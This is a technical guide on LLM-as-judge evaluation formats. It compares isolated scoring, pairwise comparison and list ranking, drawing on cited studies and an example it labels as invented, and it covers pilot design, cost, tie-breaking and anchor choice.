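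| What isolated scoring produces | What to try |
|---|---|
| Few ties, and mostly the right order | Keep isolated scoring |
| Many ties between answers that people can tell apart | Compare the tied answers, or get finer scores |
| Many ties between answers that people also rate equal | Keep the ties |
| Few ties, but often the wrong order | A better judge, clearer criteria or a verified reference, with comparison as one more thing to test |

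We can't infer any of this from a task being called "easy." In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two Gemini models judged 2,046 short descriptions of simulated moon landings. Each group of descriptions covered several ways the same flight could continue. The judges scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions two at a time, or ranked a whole group in one call. The simulator's score determined which flight was better, and a tie counted as half right.

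| Judge | Isolated scoring | Ranking the group | Comparing two | Pairs tied by isolated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The difficulty of these pairs varied too much for a single label to describe the whole task. The rankings were right almost every time when one lander crashed and the other didn't, but every format was close to chance when two flights were nearly equal.

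Comparison also helped most, by 10 to 15 points, where the answers were furthest apart. This is an exception to the idea that a capable judge should do about equally well in either format when the gap in quality is large. It happened because the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave about half of the descriptions one of two scores (731 got a 9 and 274 got a 0), so flights of clearly different quality often got the same score.

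The stronger judge was better at ranking but worse at isolated scoring, so we can't assume that a stronger model needs comparison less. The absolute accuracies are probably too low because the simulator penalised landers for details the prompt never mentioned, but this affects all three formats.

### Running a pilot

A pilot tests the formats on a sample of the real work before anyone commits to one. Here is a workable version:

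1. Write down the purpose and the measure of agreement that goes with it, before looking at any results.
2. Take 100 to 200 items, with answers from the systems that the judge will actually grade. Use as many answers per item as the real task will have.
3. Have people score every answer, two people if the budget allows.
4. Run each format on the same answers, with the same criteria and the same description of the scale. Run comparisons in both orders.
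5. Give isolated scoring as many scores per answer as the comparisons produce, using varied prompts, so that neither format gains from extra averaging.
6. Calculate the chosen measure for each format, with one rule for ties throughout.
7. Estimate the uncertainty of the *difference* between formats by resampling whole items.
8. Split the results by how far apart people rated the answers.

Resampling 200 items means drawing 200 at random with repeats allowed, keeping all the answers to each drawn item together, and recalculating the difference between the formats. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences gives a rough confidence interval. Drawing single answers instead would usually give the wrong interval, because answers to the same item aren't independent.

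Using realistic answers to test a judge matters because unrealistic ones can inflate its scores. Landesberg found that adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the test raised the judge's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at telling the ordinary answers apart.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* reports a pilot that failed for a similar reason. The researchers wanted to train a simulated lander to come down on the left half of the pad, using an LLM judge to rank its attempts. In a test before training, the judge preferred left landings to right ones 98% of the time. But an untrained lander almost always crashes, so early in training the judge had to compare crashes with each other, which the researchers hadn't tested. All five training runs ended with a lander that crashed every time. Adding speed and leg contact to the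 descriptions given to the judge helped, but only 27% of flights then landed, and the judge was still near chance on crashes of similar severity.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 200 sentences on its help pages, each translated by both system A and system B. It wants to publish the better translation of each sentence and to send every translation that deserves a score below 60 out of 100 to an editor.

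People prefer one translation for 140 of the 200 sentences and rate the two equal for the other 60. They give 80 of the 400 translations a score below 60. The judge grades each translation alone, then each pair side by side in both orders.

| Result | Isolated scoring | Side-by-side scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Right, tied and wrong on the 140 sentences | 70, 50, 20 | 108, 4, 28 |
| Accuracy, with ties counted as half right | 67.9% | 78.6% |
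| Translations the judge scores below 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Of these, translations that people also score below 60 | 64 | 40 |
| Share of the 80 bad translations found | 80% | 50% |
| System A's average lead over B (4 points according to people) | 3 points | 9 points |

Side-by-side scoring is better by 10.7 points for choosing what to publish. Suppose resampling the sentences gives an interval of about 3 to 19 points for that gap. With half as many sentences and the same percentages, the interval would be about 0 to 22 points, and the company couldn't be confident that side-by-side scoring was better.

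Isolated scoring is clearly better for finding translations that need editing. Side-by-side scores depend partly on the other translation, so the judge sends 60 acceptable translations to the editor and misses 40 bad ones.

If the company only wanted to know which system to buy, either format would work, because both put A ahead. The side-by-side scores exaggerate A's lead, which would matter if the company were deciding whether A is worth a higher price.

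### What each format costs

The number of calls to the judge grows very differently with the number of answers, *N*.

| Format | Calls per item | 4 answers | 10 answers | 15 answers | Answer texts the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated scoring | *N* | 4 | 10 | 15 | *N* |
| One ranked list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | *N* |
| Knockout tournament | *N* − 1 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 2(*N* − 1) |
| Every pair | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 | 6 | 45 | 105 | *N*(*N* − 1) |

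Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, whether the format is a tournament or a comparison of every pair. A list has too many possible orders to run them all, but a second call with the answers shuffled gives some idea of how much the order matters.

Counting calls underestimates the cost of comparing answers in pairs, because each call contains two answers. When Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini judge four answers to each of 100 prompts, comparing every pair took 1.5 times as many calls as scoring each answer in isolation, but 2.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

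Comparing every pair is practical when there are only a few answers. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system that ranks its candidates by comparing each pair in both orders. A candidate gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. With four candidates, this takes 12 calls per text.

For larger sets, some designs compare only a selection of pairs. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which chooses among an AI agent's possible next actions, compares all six pairs when there are four candidates. With more, it arranges them in a ring, compares neighbours, and then adds comparisons with a few candidates chosen as pivots. Singh and colleagues favour comparing answers with similar records because, under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing near equals gives the most information about which is stronger. That holds only if the judge's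 errors follow the model. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first when two are close, those comparisons give very little information.

Ranking all the answers in a single list can work as well as making a full set of comparisons between them. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an LLM rank 15 antenna designs by how well their performance curves met an engineer's requirements.

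| Method | Calls | Time | Cost | Rank correlation with the reference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 98 seconds | $0.02 | 0.864 |
| Every pair | 105 | 42 minutes | $0.47 | 0.854 |

The difference in correlation is too small to favour the list. When Li and colleagues shuffled the 15 designs five times, the list's correlation averaged 0.851 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the two methods performed about equally well. But the list clearly costs less, by a factor of more than 20.

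It's less clear how far this carries over to written answers. The judge read tables of numbers, which are short and easy to compare, and its prompt included an example ranking by a human expert. It's also unclear from the paper whether people or an LLM produced the reference ranking in this test. If an LLM produced it by ranking a list, that would have favoured the list method. In the test on moon-landing descriptions, which were texts, ranking a group of about seven in one call was also nearly as accurate as comparing two at a time. Ranking fifteen long essays in one prompt would be harder.

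A list is a good first choice for ranking the answers to one item. If the judge also scores the answers in the list prompt, its scores may not be comparable across items, as probably happened with Yan and colleagues' group scoring.

### Scoring alone, then comparing the ties

One mixed design scores each answer on its own, then compares only the answers that tie. The scores can still be used to apply a fixed standard, and the comparisons affect only the order of tied answers.

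In the invented example, suppose side-by-side scoring gets 36 of the 50 tied sentences right, 12 wrong and 2 tied. Using it only for those sentences would bring the totals to 106 right, 32 wrong and 2 tied, or 76.4%, most of the gain from scoring every sentence side by side. If the judge also tied 40 of the 60 sentences that people rated equal, the company would need 580 calls, 400 for isolated scoring and 180 for side-by-side scoring, compared with 800 to run both formats in full. It would use the isolated scores to make its editing list and the combined order to choose which translations to publish.

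The design can't correct the order when the judge scores a worse answer above a better one. It also saves nothing if the judge almost always gives the top score to more than one answer, as Landesberg's judge did with four answers per prompt.

A verdict can need checking even when one answer has a clear lead. Landesberg compared ways to choose a quarter of the prompts to send for a more reliable verdict. Choosing the prompts with the smallest lead captured only 5% of the possible improvement. Landesberg also asked the judge for a confidence interval with each score, and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26%. These intervals were too narrow, but they were still a rough guide to which prompts would benefit from a second opinion.

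*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) combines the formats in a similar way. The judge first checks each candidate separately against a list of criteria, and makes further calls where they could change the ranking. It then compares the top two candidates directly, in both orders. This method suits someone who needs only the winner, but it fails if the best answer doesn't reach the top two.

When answers tie, scoring them again in isolation is simpler than comparing them. Scoring every answer five times took 20 calls per prompt and made Landesberg's judge only slightly more accurate. In a simulation based on those scores, the judge re-scored only the top two answers, and only when they were less than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. This kept 87% of the small gain with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt.

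*TrustJudge* (2025) reduces ties without adding answers or repeated calls. It asks the judge for a score on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5. Instead of using only the score the judge prints, it averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose one answer has an 80% chance of a 90 and a 20% chance of an 80, and another has a 60% chance of a 90 and a 40% chance of an 80. The judge prints 90 for both, but their averages are 88 and 86. The user can then decide how small a difference should count as a tie.

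The probabilities are important because a judge may use only a few of the scores on a finer scale, as Landesberg's did. Some model providers don't reveal the probabilities, in which case the alternatives are repeated scoring or comparison.

### Comparing answers after the scores bunch together

A second comparative pass replaces the isolated scores instead of just breaking ties. In *You're Hired*, the interviewing model, Qwen2.5-7B, re-scored up to ten anonymous transcripts at a time. For a pool of 32 candidates, the researchers averaged the scores over three different groupings. If candidates still tied, a final pass forced a strict ranking and moved their scores slightly apart.

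Scoring candidates against each other and then breaking ties makes sense for choosing four out of ten, since the selection needs an order. It also makes the scores less suitable as grades. The original scale reserved 9 and 10 for technically flawless answers, while the new scores depend on the other candidates in the group, and the tie-breaking step separates tied candidates even if they are equally good.

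There is no direct evidence that the second pass improved the choice, because the researchers didn't compare the selected teams with those the original scores would have produced. The whole interview procedure beat random selection in 9 of 12 tests with ten candidates, but in only 6 of 12 with 32. The result may be weaker with 32 candidates because they don't fit in one group, so their scores came from different comparisons. But the larger pool was also much more varied, and the tests can't separate the two explanations.

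A cautious user would keep the original scores and add the comparative ranking in a separate column. A pilot could then show which better matches human judgments.

### Comparing answers only during training

Someone who can train a judge may be able to use comparisons during training and still have the judge grade each answer on its own. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to decide whether an answer meets one criterion, such as containing no invented facts.

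For each training answer, another model wrote a second answer to the same question that was as similar as possible but should get the opposite verdict. A third model compared the two in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if that model gave the intended verdict both times. They then trained the judge on a mix of single answers and pairs. In the final tests, the judge saw one answer at a time.

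| Training | Average Macro-F1 on single answers, six criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Two judges trained separately, then merged | 86.6 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs of answers helped when added to training on single answers, but was nearly useless alone. That fits the judge's final task of applying a fixed standard. A judge trained only to say which of two answers meets a criterion doesn't have to learn to tell whether a single answer meets it.

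The gain of 2.5 points over training on single answers is modest. It was largest for detecting invented facts, at 4.7 points, and on one safety criterion it was no larger than the variation between runs. Joint training also used extra examples that stronger models wrote and checked, so some of the gain may come from those examples rather than the comparison. Zangooei and colleagues tested only yes-or-no criteria. A scale from 0 to 100 would need counterparts that differ by a known amount, which are much harder to write.

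Still, this design is attractive for grading many answers against one stable standard. The comparisons cost money only during training, and no rival answer can affect a score afterwards. Züfle and colleagues' trained version of COMET also learned from other translations, but it needs another translation as input every time it scores one.

### Which answers to show

People who rank many systems by having a judge compare answers often save money by comparing each system only with a single fixed one, called an anchor. For 22 systems, this takes 21 comparisons per prompt instead of the 231 needed to compare every pair.

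*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. Five judges compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, for a total of more than 850,000 comparisons. The researchers then used each model in turn as the anchor and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from all pairs and with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

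The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors, the fixed opponents that other models are compared against. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every other model. When two models both lose to o3, we can't tell which of them is better. The average pair of models got different results against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against o3 Mini, a mid-strength model.

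This waste makes small differences hard to detect. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Detecting this with 80% probability takes 617 such prompts. If 61% of all prompts separate the models, the benchmark needs about 1,010 prompts in total, and if 45% do, it needs about 1,370. It has 750, which is too few to reliably distinguish models this close, even with the best anchor.

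The best and worst anchors differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in Kendall's tau with the human ranking, depending on the judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18 when they compared all pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. The comparison is a little unfair, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to differ more than the best and worst of 5 judges, but an effect of that size is worth avoiding when it is so easy to avoid.

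Using more prompts doesn't make up for a bad anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average anchor agreed with the human ranking about as well as comparing all pairs did once there were around 600 prompts, but using o3 as the anchor still did much worse.

With two or three systems, it is practical to compare every pair, since three systems make only three pairs. If the question is whether a new method beats an existing one, the existing one makes sense as the anchor, but the results don't support conclusions about the other systems. A full ranking of many systems calls for an anchor from the middle of the group, tested on about ten prompts. In the study, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors.

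"Middle" here means the middle of the systems under test. A model that is average among all chatbots would be a poor anchor for five excellent models, because it would lose to all of them.

These results concern rankings of systems from pairwise choices, so they don't show that a middling answer alongside produces the best *scores*. Yuan and colleagues' experiment gives some support for variety, since groups that mixed good and bad replies led to better agreement than groups of similar quality. Picking the best answer to one item usually requires no anchor, because the other candidates are the relevant comparison. When systems are ranked with side-by-side scores, each should be compared with the same opponents equally often and in both positions, so that none gains from weaker opponents or a favourable position.
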